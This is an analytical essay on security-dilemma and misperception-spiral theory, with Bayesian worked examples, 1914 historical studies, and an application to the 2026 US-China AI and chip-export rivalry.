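Glaser makes two other points that complicate the search for a single motive. A rival government contains people who disagree, and a threat from abroad may make its policy more aggressive by giving hard-liners more control over it, without changing anyone's mind. A government may also be bad at evaluating its own strategy. Its greed can help provoke an alliance against it, and if it fails to see its own part in that, it can come to sincerely fear that hostile powers are surrounding it.

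### How much a build-up should change an estimate

A numerical example makes the central mistake in a spiral easier to see. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is aggressive and a 70% chance that it is only afraid. The rival then begins a large arms build-up. There is a 95% chance that an aggressive rival would do this, and an 80% chance that a fearful rival would, given what the analyst's own country has been doing.

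Imagine 1,000 rivals that fit this description. Of the 300 aggressive ones, 285 build up. Of the 700 fearful ones, 560 build up. That makes 845 build-ups, and aggressive rivals are responsible for 285 of them, or about 34%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 ÷ 0.845 ≈ 0.34

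The build-up should barely move the analyst, from 30% to 34%, because nearly everyone in the rival's position would have done the same.

Now suppose the analyst thinks that a fearful rival would build up only 10% of the time. Then only 70 of the 700 fearful rivals build up, and the aggressive ones account for 285 of the 355 cases, so the estimated chance that the rival is aggressive jumps to about 80%. The analyst started with the same opinion, saw the same event and did the arithmetic correctly, but forgot how their own country looks from outside. Someone who thinks "we threaten nobody" will also think that a rival with peaceful aims has no reason to arm.

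The mistaken analyst puts the probability that the rival is aggressive at 80% after one build-up. Correctly interpreted, it would take thirteen build-ups in a row to justify that estimate, if each were independent evidence. In practice it would take more, since successive build-ups usually belong to one programme and add little new information. Restraint is far more informative, because so few aggressive rivals would pass up the chance to build up. If the rival does not build up, the correct estimate falls from 30% to about 10%.

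An analyst can also make the opposite mistake. If a country really has done nothing that would alarm a reasonable neighbour, 10% may be the right figure, and an analyst who insists on 80% is making excuses for an aggressor. Even a 34% chance that a powerful neighbour is planning an attack would justify a good deal of defensive spending, because policy depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as on how likely an attack is.

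The example suggests a procedure:

1. Write down the chance that the rival is aggressive before looking at the latest event.
2. List what one's own side has done lately, including the things it thinks of as routine, as the rival's military planners would list them.
3. Estimate how likely a frightened rival would be to do what this one has just done, in the light of that list.
4. Estimate the same for an aggressive rival.
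5. Compare the two figures. If they are close, the event is poor evidence, however alarming it feels, and the analyst should look for something that only one kind of rival would do.

Nobody knows these probabilities precisely. But when people who disagree about a rival write them down, they have to say whether they disagree about the rival's character or about how the rival sees their country.

### Whether peaceful states can identify each other

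The worked example assumes that the analyst makes a mistake. Political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) models what happens when nobody does. Each of its two states may be greedy or want only security, and each is unsure of the other's motives and of how much the other fears it. In this model, an arms build-up rationally makes the other side more suspicious, without any psychological bias. A state that wants only security may see this and refrain from building to show that it is harmless, which is especially likely if it is weak or would find an arms race expensive.

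Kydd took the idea further in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Peaceful and hostile states lose equally if they cooperate and the other side takes advantage, but a hostile state that cooperates also gives up what it could have gained by taking advantage itself. There should therefore always be some level of risk that a peaceful state will accept and a hostile one will not. However much two peaceful states distrust each other at first, they can start with a cooperative step that carries about that much risk and go on to larger ones. Such steps are *costly signals*, acts of restraint that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating.

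This is a serious objection to the spiral model. If Kydd is right, two rational states that want only security should eventually recognize this about each other, so a rivalry that lasts for decades is some evidence that at least one of them wants more than security. Kydd judged that the Cold War was mostly a conflict of this kind, with a potentially expansionist Soviet Union on one side.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the argument on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played 8,046 turns at Purdue University. A computer paired the players and assigned each a benign or hostile type. Benign players earned a dollar if both players cooperated and 67 cents if they cheated a partner who cooperated. For hostile players, these two amounts were swapped. Players of either type earned nothing if they cooperated and were cheated, and 33 cents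 each if neither cooperated. Players knew their own type but only the odds of their partner's. They chose whether to cooperate in each of two rounds, and the stakes in the first ranged from a fifth of those in the second to double.

Kydd's mechanism worked, though more weakly than his theory implies. When the stakes in the first round were low, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in it were benign. When the stakes were high, nearly 85% were, but benign players were much less willing to cooperate. Pairs of benign players did best at intermediate stakes. Even then, 60–80% of those pairs ended in conflict when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions to favour cooperation, and the theory predicted that benign pairs would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Students playing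 for a dollar are a poor stand-in for a cabinet, but they at least had clear rules and knew exactly what their partner had done.

Cooperation can also fail when each state is certain that the other is peaceful. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two states that are slightly unsure whether attack or defence has the advantage. A state whose information favours attack will not cooperate. A state with slightly more reassuring information worries that the other has alarming information, so it does not cooperate either. The same reasoning repeats for a state with still more reassuring information, until neither state cooperates whatever its information. In many versions of the model, talking does not help.

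Real leaders do not follow such a chain to its end, and Acharya and Ramsay present it as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions of each other. The result also holds only if cooperating with a partner who might not reciprocate is fairly dangerous. But it shows that learning a rival's motive is not always enough. Washington and Beijing could each accept that the other wanted only safety and still race, if neither was sure what the other believed about the value of striking first.

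Some scholars think there is little point in looking for motives. Rosato argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always in a security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If so, a fearful great power in the worked example would build up about as often as an aggressive one, and an observer could not use a build-up to tell them apart. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, replied to an earlier article in which Rosato had called great powers' intentions inscrutable. The Purdue results fall between the two positions. Cooperative behaviour gave some information about a player's type, but not enough to end the uncertainty, and it helped least where trust was lowest.

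### What leaders noticed in 1914 and later

In the 1960s, Holsti, Brody and North at Stanford University tried to measure misperception in the July crisis. They reasoned that heads of state know the world only through their own perceptions, so a historian has to study what they perceived as well as what happened. The group picked out each statement in the published diplomatic documents in which a leader described one state's attitude or action towards another, and judges rated its hostility on a nine-point scale. The researchers divided the crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of text, which made the early periods long and the last ones very short. They then compared the ratings with the military moves of the time.

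They found that Austria-Hungary and Germany saw the other side's actions as more violent than the researchers' own scale rated them, while France, Russia and Britain tended to underrate the violence of Austria-Hungary's and Germany's actions. Dina Zinnes, working on the same material, found that governments which perceived more hostility also expressed more of it. *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965) examined how leaders under stress perceived time and their options. The leaders tended to write about their own side as acting from necessity and about their enemies as free to choose. This habit leads to the mistake in the worked example, because a minister who thinks his own mobilization was unavoidable and the enemy's was a free choice will treat the enemy's as proof of bad intentions.

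The Stanford results are in some tension with Levy and Zagare's finding that overconfidence was at the centre of the crisis, but both can be true. Berlin seems to have exaggerated how much its neighbours hated it while also underestimating their willingness to fight.

The studies have had severe critics, including Jervis (1967) in *The Costs of the Scientific Study of Politics*. The coding measures how hostile a statement sounds, but it cannot establish whether the writer was wrong. Serbian officials who thought that Austria-Hungary meant to crush their country, for example, were right. Diplomats also write to persuade. A minister who wants an ally's help has reason to describe the enemy as menacing, and a coder who takes the words at face value will record a perception that the minister may never have had. The sources are also uneven. The researchers had almost no Serbian documents, governments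 had published many of the others after the war to defend their own conduct, and unrecorded conversations are missing.

Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, avoids part of this problem by studying how each side reported the other's words. British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents of 1914 exaggerated the language of power and domination in the other side's statements and toned it down in their own side's. The gap widened as the crisis went on. Winter contrasts this with American and Soviet newspapers during the Cuban missile crisis, which ended peacefully. Two crises are too few to show that the distortion causes wars. But this evidence of distortion is better than the Stanford group's, because a report can be checked against what the speaker said.

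Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines which evidence governments use to judge an adversary's long-term aims. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She tested three explanations. The first is that observers look for actions that involve a sacrifice, such as withdrawing troops from a foreign war. The second is that they watch for changes in the adversary's armed forces. The third, which she proposed, is that they attend selectively, with political leaders relying on vivid personal impressions and their own theories, and intelligence services relying on the military inventories they spend most of their time counting.

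Selective attention fitted the three cases best. Neville Chamberlain came back from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. Reagan's opinion of Soviet intentions improved over several meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev. Both leaders trusted their own impressions, but only Reagan was right to do so. Yarhi-Milo does not judge whether the assessments were correct, so her work cannot show which indicators are best. It does show that two parts of one government may be answering different questions. A president who says that a rival leader is sincere and an intelligence chief who points to new missiles do not necessarily disagree about any fact.

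She also found reason to expect that people who start out suspicious will dismiss reassuring acts as deception or the result of economic trouble at home. Committees may make this worse. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne and three colleagues compared groups with individuals in a large experiment on judging an adversary's resolve. The groups started with higher estimates and changed them less when new information arrived. Resolve is not the same as hostility, but a committee that a government relies on to correct a leader's first impression may instead make that impression harder to change.

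*The Damocles Delusion* finds that people who feel their state is powerful rely more on gut feeling and see more threats. Experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and an analysis of American Cold War texts all support this conclusion. If it is right, the stronger side in a rivalry won't necessarily judge more calmly, and fear in a rising or leading country may be genuine even when outsiders find it absurd.

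### Asking people to take the other side's view

*Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek 2024) tested whether imagining a rival's position helps people remember how their own country's conduct looks to that rival. It used matching survey experiments in the United States and China, so that each public judged the other country, and asked a random subset of respondents to consider the situation from the other side's point of view. Both publics showed the kind of reasoning that drives a security dilemma. Perspective-taking was a weaker remedy than scholars had assumed, and it sometimes made people more hostile when they saw the other country as a threat to their own country's identity or goals.

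The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because someone who honestly imagines a rival's position may discover that the rival wants something intolerable, and is then right to be more alarmed. Imagining the rival's position ought to make judgements more accurate, and will make them kinder only if the rival deserves it. The experiments could not test accuracy, since nobody knows the true intentions of either government.

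Other work on the two countries is similarly mixed. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reanalyses American and Chinese survey data on the South China Sea dispute, finds that perspective-taking reduces support for escalation, but that changed beliefs about the security dilemma explain little of the effect. Nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, Abbe (2026) warns American officials that perspective-taking has its own risks, partly because habits of judgement differ between the two countries. An official who asks "what would I do in Beijing's place?" may assume that Chinese leaders reason as Americans do.

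All these surveys are of ordinary citizens, who do not see intelligence reports or have to live with the results of a decision. For officials, the most defensible use of perspective-taking is the limited one in the procedure above, which is to estimate how a frightened rival would react to a specific list of actions and have people who know the rival well challenge the answer.

### Observations that separate fear from aggression

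Brown's *An Exploration of the Nascent AI Race Dynamics* lists four conditions for a security dilemma: both states seek only security, they accumulate power to get it, each visibly reacts to the other, and the balance between attack and defence has to be taken into account. An outsider can study the last three fairly directly. The first, about motives, is harder to judge, and these observations bear on it. A rival that is both greedy and afraid will give mixed results. Such results are a reason to take Glaser's overlooked case seriously, but they don't justify discarding the checklist.

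- *Timing.* A frightened rival speeds up after its opponent's moves and slows down when they ease. An aggressive one keeps more closely to its own timetable. Long projects blur the difference, because a programme that began in fear can take years to stop.
- *Unnecessary offence.* Glaser notes that offensive forces are more suspicious when a state could have protected itself without them. Even then, the state may want them as a bargaining chip, or its armed forces may have won an argument at home.
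- *Gains left alone.* A state that passes up a cheap and safe chance to expand is probably not very greedy. If the chance was expensive or risky, its restraint means much less, since an opportunist would also have waited.
- *The response to a concession.* A frightened rival is likely to relax or reciprocate, and an aggressive one to ask for more. The safest concession to test this with meets a reasonable complaint and adds nothing to the rival's power to take other things.
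- *The content of its demands.* Some demands would make a frightened state safer if others met them. Demands that would add nothing to its safety, or that grow as its strength grows, point to greed.
- *Fear expressed in private.* Leaders gain something by claiming in public to be afraid. The same fear in internal papers, or in arguments between officials who did not expect outsiders to hear them, is much better evidence that they mean it.

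## Checking how Washington and Beijing read each other's AI programmes

The public record can show that the American and Chinese governments attribute hostile aims to each other's AI programmes. A misperception spiral also requires at least one of them to be mistaken, which is much harder to show.

### What American officials have said

The American official to follow is Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who calls himself one of the "point people" on AI policy and the lead on economic relations with China. On 23 June 2026 he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was "China getting ahead of us". Seth (2026) reports in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that he ranked this above safety and job losses. The two governments had agreed in May to hold formal talks on AI, and Bessent said China was willing to talk "because we are ahead,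 so we have to stay ahead".

He may be right, since the weaker side in a competition often has more to gain from limits. But his explanation leaves out the possibility that Beijing worries about AI for its own reasons. He credited American strength when China agreed to talk, and he could have called China hostile if it had refused. An official who reasons this way will learn very little about China's motives from its willingness to negotiate.

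Bessent was more dramatic on 8 September, a few weeks before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump at the White House. He said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, took this as a sign of American anxiety. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports that Bessent also said that day that the Chinese copy American models and "can never get ahead of us". The two remarks are consistent only if he thinks the American lead is safe for as long as Washington defends it.

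Bessent also claimed that Chinese propaganda had helped stir up rural protests against data centres, according to *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了* (2026) ("Bessent: if American AI loses to China, everything else is for nothing"), an article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网. The same article lists electricity prices, water use and noise among the causes of local opposition, none of which needs a foreign explanation.

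Trump's version that month was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the remark and notes that his administration has announced a goal of "global AI dominance". When Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up an incident channel, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

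By 10 November another summit was near, and Bessent's tone was milder. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations that a new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in an interview ten days later, after the summit, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computer systems.

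The tone clearly varied with the audience and the diplomatic calendar. Bessent was harshest at an event run by Breitbart, a conservative news site, and mildest before a group that promotes better relations with China. But from June to November he kept insisting that the United States had to stay ahead. In terms of Levy's rankings, this is a preference more than a perception. Washington seems to prefer leading a race over any agreement that would mean losing its lead, and better information about China would not necessarily change that.

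### How Beijing describes American aims

Chinese officials combine calls for cooperation with accusations of bullying. In May Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the two leading AI powers needed to work together. His colleague Mao Ning repeated this on 9 September, but she also dismissed American accusations of copying as smears and attributed China's progress to its own "self-reliance and strength".

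China's commerce ministry was blunter the same day, when its spokesperson accused Washington of technological hegemony and of seeking a monopoly over computing power, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. They also quote Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory on human-machine interaction at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Liu argues that the progress of Chinese models has made Americans anxious about their technological edge, and that Washington links Chinese companies to the military to justify more sanctions. In his account, Americans fear losing first place but do not really fear for their safety.

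Chen and Li write for *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, so Liu's comments are better evidence of the message Beijing wants to send than of what Chinese scholars think when they are free to disagree. The article also shows how quickly one side can use the other's domestic rhetoric as evidence. Bessent told the Breitbart audience that there would be "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". By the next evening, the article had presented the quotation to Chinese readers as proof of American anxiety.

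The two governments complain about different things. American officials talk about what China might do with powerful AI. In these statements, Chinese officials hardly mention what the United States might do with it, and object instead to Washington's efforts to slow Chinese companies. Beijing may not be very afraid of American AI, or it may not want to admit that it is.

Vocabulary can also cause confusion. Since September the American government has used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so an official notice about "super intelligence chips" concerns the ordinary chips in AI data centres. A foreign analyst could easily think the notice announces a race to build machines far more capable than people. The Chinese commerce ministry, at least, avoided this mistake in November and referred simply to advanced semiconductors.

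### The limits on remote access to chips

Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent time on such chips in another country's data centres. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to limit this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes its main provisions:

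- Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which by Nvidia's specifications is roughly 750 H100 chips.
- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned customers.
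- Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. BIS (2026), the bureau's announcement, justifies it as a defensive measure because remote access let restricted users get around existing controls on technology that could threaten national security. The announcement also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. So Bessent's department was drafting new limits on China at about the time he was promoting a dialogue to prevent misunderstanding.

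Beijing gave a different explanation on 17 November. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and an unjustified attempt to hold back China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders. It asked Washington to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if it did not, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports.

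The rule gives each side some support. American officials chose the five countries because they saw a high risk of smuggling through them, which fits a security motive. But the limit on remote access covers every Chinese company, including those with no links to the armed forces, and 750 H100s is less than 1% of the estimated computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit Chinese frontier models "for military and civilian purposes". Beijing is therefore right that the controls hold back its industry. It is harder to say whether that is their purpose or a side effect Washington accepts for the sake of security. A defender of the rule could reply that nobody can tell in advance which civilian models an army will use, and that a higher threshold would let Chinese developers spread their work across many unconnected sites.

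American policy has also been too inconsistent to fit a settled plan to suppress Chinese AI. Washington lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier but still powerful chip, under licence. The November rule formally scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide licensing of advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues cite looser chip controls as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently either.

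China had apparently not carried out its November threat by early December. That is only weak evidence of restraint, because the 90-day deadline does not fall until mid-February 2027 and Chinese companies may not yet have lost much.

Beijing sometimes retaliates. In August, in response to US Federal Communications Commission restrictions on Chinese equipment such as routers, drones and submarine cables, it tightened export controls on drone technology, barred six American entities from dealings in China and opened a security review of imported printers. The commerce ministry called these steps "overall restrained" and warned of more if Washington went further, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). The exchange shows how Beijing responds to pressure, but it provides little evidence of Beijing's aims in AI because it concerned telecommunications and hardware.

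### The accusations of copying

*Distillation* means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. It gives a laboratory some of the benefit of expensive research at a much lower cost. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that outsiders had distilled their models without permission. Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

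The two governments then joined the dispute. On 23 April a White House memo accused actors based mainly in China of deliberate, "industrial-scale" copying of AI models. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that the abilities of copied models might not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July Washington threatened sanctions, and within days Beijing replied that American companies trained their models on Chinese ones, The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026) reports.

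On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory that named six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024. They thought the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness", and argued that it helped China improve military and hacking capabilities that it could use against the United States and its allies.

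The Chinese commerce ministry answered that developers everywhere use distillation, that the technique is neutral, and that American complaints showed a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to punish Chinese companies. The American agencies had already recognized distillation as "legitimate and useful" in research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They objected that the companies had broken the American developers' terms of use to get access. In its reported remarks, the ministry did not answer that charge.

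If the accusations are true, they are good evidence about the companies' conduct but poor evidence about the Chinese government's aims. A laboratory that is short of chips and a few months behind has strong commercial reasons to copy, whatever its government wants. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the government is aggressive, and that its laboratories would copy 95% of the time if it were aggressive and 90% of the time if it were only afraid. By Bayes' rule, learning of the copying should raise the estimate only to 31%. Official "awareness" adds little, because a government that watches its companies closely would probably know in either case. Proof that officials had ordered the copying would add much more, but the published accounts of the advisory do not describe any.

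Export controls also make copying more attractive, since a laboratory that collects answers from an American model benefits from American chips without owning any. Washington's controls may therefore cause some of the copying that officials later cite as a sign of Chinese hostility, which would come close to a spiral. But this kind of copying, known as distillation, is cheap and common, and Chinese laboratories would probably have done much of it even with all the chips they wanted.

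### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They do not see the secrecy and tight technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also argue that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States.

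Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, calls the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "the most dangerous fiction" in a chapter title. He concludes that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who draw on his work, add that some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. Technology companies do much of the lobbying and gain from policies that help them compete.

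But a company that wanted less regulation would talk about a Chinese race whether or not there was one, so its motive doesn't show that the claim is false. China's conduct is better evidence, and some of it supports Rendall and colleagues. Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their best models, which a government running a secret race for dominance would be unlikely to allow.

China has also bought few H200s. Bessent said on 20 November that there was a "paucity of orders" because the Chinese were trying to build their own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. Buying so few fits a government that mainly fears dependence on an unfriendly supplier better than one that expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest, which would presumably buy every good chip it could get. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a government planning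 for a long race would also want to protect its own chip industry, and until November Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad more easily.

However, "at least in public" is a large qualification, because China's leaders deliberate in private. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. China is also competing hard to build more powerful models, even if it has not made superintelligence the goal.

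Americans also have reasons to fear Chinese AI that have nothing to do with superintelligence. In August 2026 the NSA and other American agencies warned that a China-linked hacking group was targeting the military and critical infrastructure (NSA 2026). A year earlier CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had described a deliberate and sustained campaign by Chinese state hackers to gain long-term access to critical infrastructure networks around the world. If these reports are accurate, better AI would make an existing threat worse, but they do not show why China would want this access. A government might seek it because it was planning a war or because it expected to be forced into one.

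Some Americans think China's aims are threatening enough to justify a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that could match people at most mental work. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could later use part of it to work on safety. His argument would hold even if China were not racing yet, because it depends on what the Chinese government might do with superintelligence.

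Rendall and colleagues accept that the fear of permanent totalitarian rule is reasonable. But they argue that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home, that China might go to war before the United States reached its goal, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for the safety work that was supposed to justify the lead. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative of a race becomes widely accepted.

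The public evidence probably does not show that China is racing to build superintelligence. This does not mean Chinese aims are harmless, and an American official can reject the claim of a race and still want to keep the best chips from China.

### Real conflicts and possible misreadings

Much of the rivalry would remain if each government understood the other perfectly.

| Issue | Where interests conflict | What one side may be misreading |
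|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Washington wants to limit China's military AI, and Beijing wants its companies to have the chips | Beijing may mistake a clumsy security measure for a plan to hold back the whole economy |
| Copying | Chinese laboratories gain cheaply from research that American ones paid for | Washington may mistake commercial behaviour for a government plan |
| Hacking | Access to American infrastructure would help China in a war | Washington may mistake preparation for a possible war for a decision to start one |
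| Leadership in AI | Both governments want their own companies to do best | Washington may credit Beijing with a race to superintelligence that it has not begun |

The chip rule comes closest to meeting the test for a spiral. Its purpose was at least partly defensive, and Beijing called it coercion. But Beijing has so far responded only with protests and a threat, and no American official is on record as treating these as confirmation of Chinese hostility. The two leaders met three days after the rule came out and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Both governments infer hostile aims from each other's actions, but there is not yet evidence of a full spiral.

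### The evidence that only the governments have

Internal papers could change this judgement in either direction. The most useful Chinese papers would be the leadership's assessments of American aims and any orders or budgets for superintelligence. If officials in Beijing privately described the chip controls as preparation for an attack, they would be hiding a much greater fear behind their public talk of economic coercion. Rendall and colleagues would be wrong if those officials wrote that superintelligence would let China dictate terms to its rivals.

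On the American side, the drafts of the November rule would show whether officials wanted mainly to limit Chinese military power or to protect a commercial lead, and whether anyone predicted how Beijing would interpret the rule. The intelligence behind the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" would show whether it rests on intercepted orders or only on the assumption that Beijing knows what large Chinese companies do.

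Outsiders also don't know what Trump and Xi think of each other. The two met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Yarhi-Milo's work suggests that leaders judge an adversary by such meetings while their intelligence services count its weapons, so Trump may have formed a view of Xi quite different from the one in his agencies' advisories.

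The February licensing deadline should provide some public evidence sooner than any archive will. If Beijing retaliates in proportion to what its companies lose, and eases off when Washington grants licences, it will look as though it is responding to pressure. If it keeps adding measures after the pressure eases, fear of American controls will be a less convincing explanation for its actions.

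## Checking for pressure to move first

A government that fears its rival can usually wait and learn more. It is in greater danger when it believes that waiting could make it lose the war. Many people think mobilization plans put Europe's governments under this pressure in July 1914, so checking for it in AI rivalry has to start with how those plans worked.

### How mobilization could lead to war

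In peacetime, most of the men who would fight for a European power were living at home as civilians, so the side that finished mobilizing first would have more troops ready for the opening battles. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), in *New Light on 1914?*, disagree about how far this forced anyone's hand, but the sequence is fairly clear:

1. *Russia began in secret.* On 24 and 25 July, ministers in St Petersburg approved measures short of mobilization that would let the army mobilize faster later. They hoped Germany would not notice. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to keep an enemy calm during such a period.
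2. *Germany found out.* German army intelligence soon picked up signs of the preparations. On 28 July Moltke, the chief of the general staff, warned in a memorandum that Germany's military position was getting worse from day to day.
3. *Russia ordered general mobilization.* German planners expected Russia to need about six weeks to gather its armies. They meant to defeat France in that time, while leaving few troops in the east. As Sass (2014), in *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*, puts it, the Tsar's order of 30 July started the clock, and each day that passed left Germany less time to beat France.
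4. *Germany had to take Liège.* Moltke planned to reach France through Belgium without crossing the Netherlands, so two of his armies had to pass the fortress city of Liège, which controlled the main roads and railways. According to *August 3, 1914*, an account of the plan, the general staff decided in 1911 to seize the city by surprise. Université de Liège explains that the gaps between the outer forts were the weak points, and that German troops could get through them easily if the Belgians had not organized a defence.

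Germany's mobilization differed from the others because its plan included a surprise attack on Liège, in neutral Belgium, within days of the order, before the Belgians were ready. Russia and France could mobilize and then hold their armies behind their own frontiers while diplomats talked. The German surprise mostly failed, as Belgium mobilized on 31 July and the first assault on the forts went badly. German troops entered the city on 7 August, but the last forts held out until the middle of the month.

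### Whether the timetables took over

In *War by Timetable* (1969), the British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that statesmen used mobilization as a diplomatic threat and then found that, because of the railway schedules, the decision was no longer theirs. Barbara Tuchman wrote that the leaders tried to back away, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

Trachtenberg thinks this lets the politicians off too lightly, because they knew what mobilization meant. The Russians hid their early measures, which they would have had no reason to do if they had thought them harmless. On 30 July, the French urged them to claim that they were slowing their preparations for the sake of peace, while continuing them. The Tsar's behaviour also suggests that he did not see mobilization as a routine precaution. He approved general mobilization on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after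 a telegram from the Kaiser, and gave way the next day only after his foreign minister had argued with him at length.

Taylor has a better case on the details. The general staff kept the Liège plan secret, especially from the Kaiser, whom it considered a gossip. German politicians may have known that mobilization would probably bring war without knowing that their own army had to attack Belgium almost at once. On 1 August the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war, and asked Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke told him this was impossible because the staff no longer had an up-to-date plan for it.

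But the governments also gave up some military advantage for political reasons, which they would be unlikely to have done if hours had been decisive. Mulligan notes that President Poincaré kept French troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no stray incident could make France look like the aggressor. In Berlin, the chancellor held back his generals until Russia had mobilized, partly to persuade German socialists that the war was defensive. So the pressure to move first was real, but political leaders could resist it for a few days when they had a strong enough reason.

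Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilization cut short a negotiation that might have succeeded, but notes that there had been little serious negotiation until earlier military measures convinced Berlin that Russia was not bluffing. Those measures made compromise attractive even as they made war more likely. Scott Bessent makes a similar argument when he claims that China agreed to AI talks because the United States was ahead. He could be right even if the American build-up also makes Beijing more afraid.

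### When fear of an attack makes attacking pay

A small calculation shows how much depends on the advantage of going first. Suppose that winning everything is worth 1 to a government and losing everything is worth 0. Peace is worth 0.5, and a war costs 0.3 whoever wins. If moving first wins 60% of the time and moving second wins 40%, then:

- attacking first is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3
- waiting and being attacked is worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1
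- waiting and not being attacked is worth 0.5

A government that was sure of peace would wait, since 0.5 is better than 0.3. If it was sure that its rival was about to attack, it would attack first, since 0.3 is better than 0.1. The point where it would change its mind is:

(0.5 − 0.3) ÷ (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5

It should attack only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to strike.

Now let moving first win 75% of the time and moving second 25%. Attacking first is worth 0.45, and being attacked is worth −0.05:

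(0.5 − 0.45) ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 0.09

A 9% chance of being attacked is now enough to give a government reason to move first, and one alarming intelligence report might raise its estimate that high. Its rival can do the same calculation. Each side then has more reason to worry because it knows how little it would take to provoke the other, even if neither wants anything that belongs to the other.

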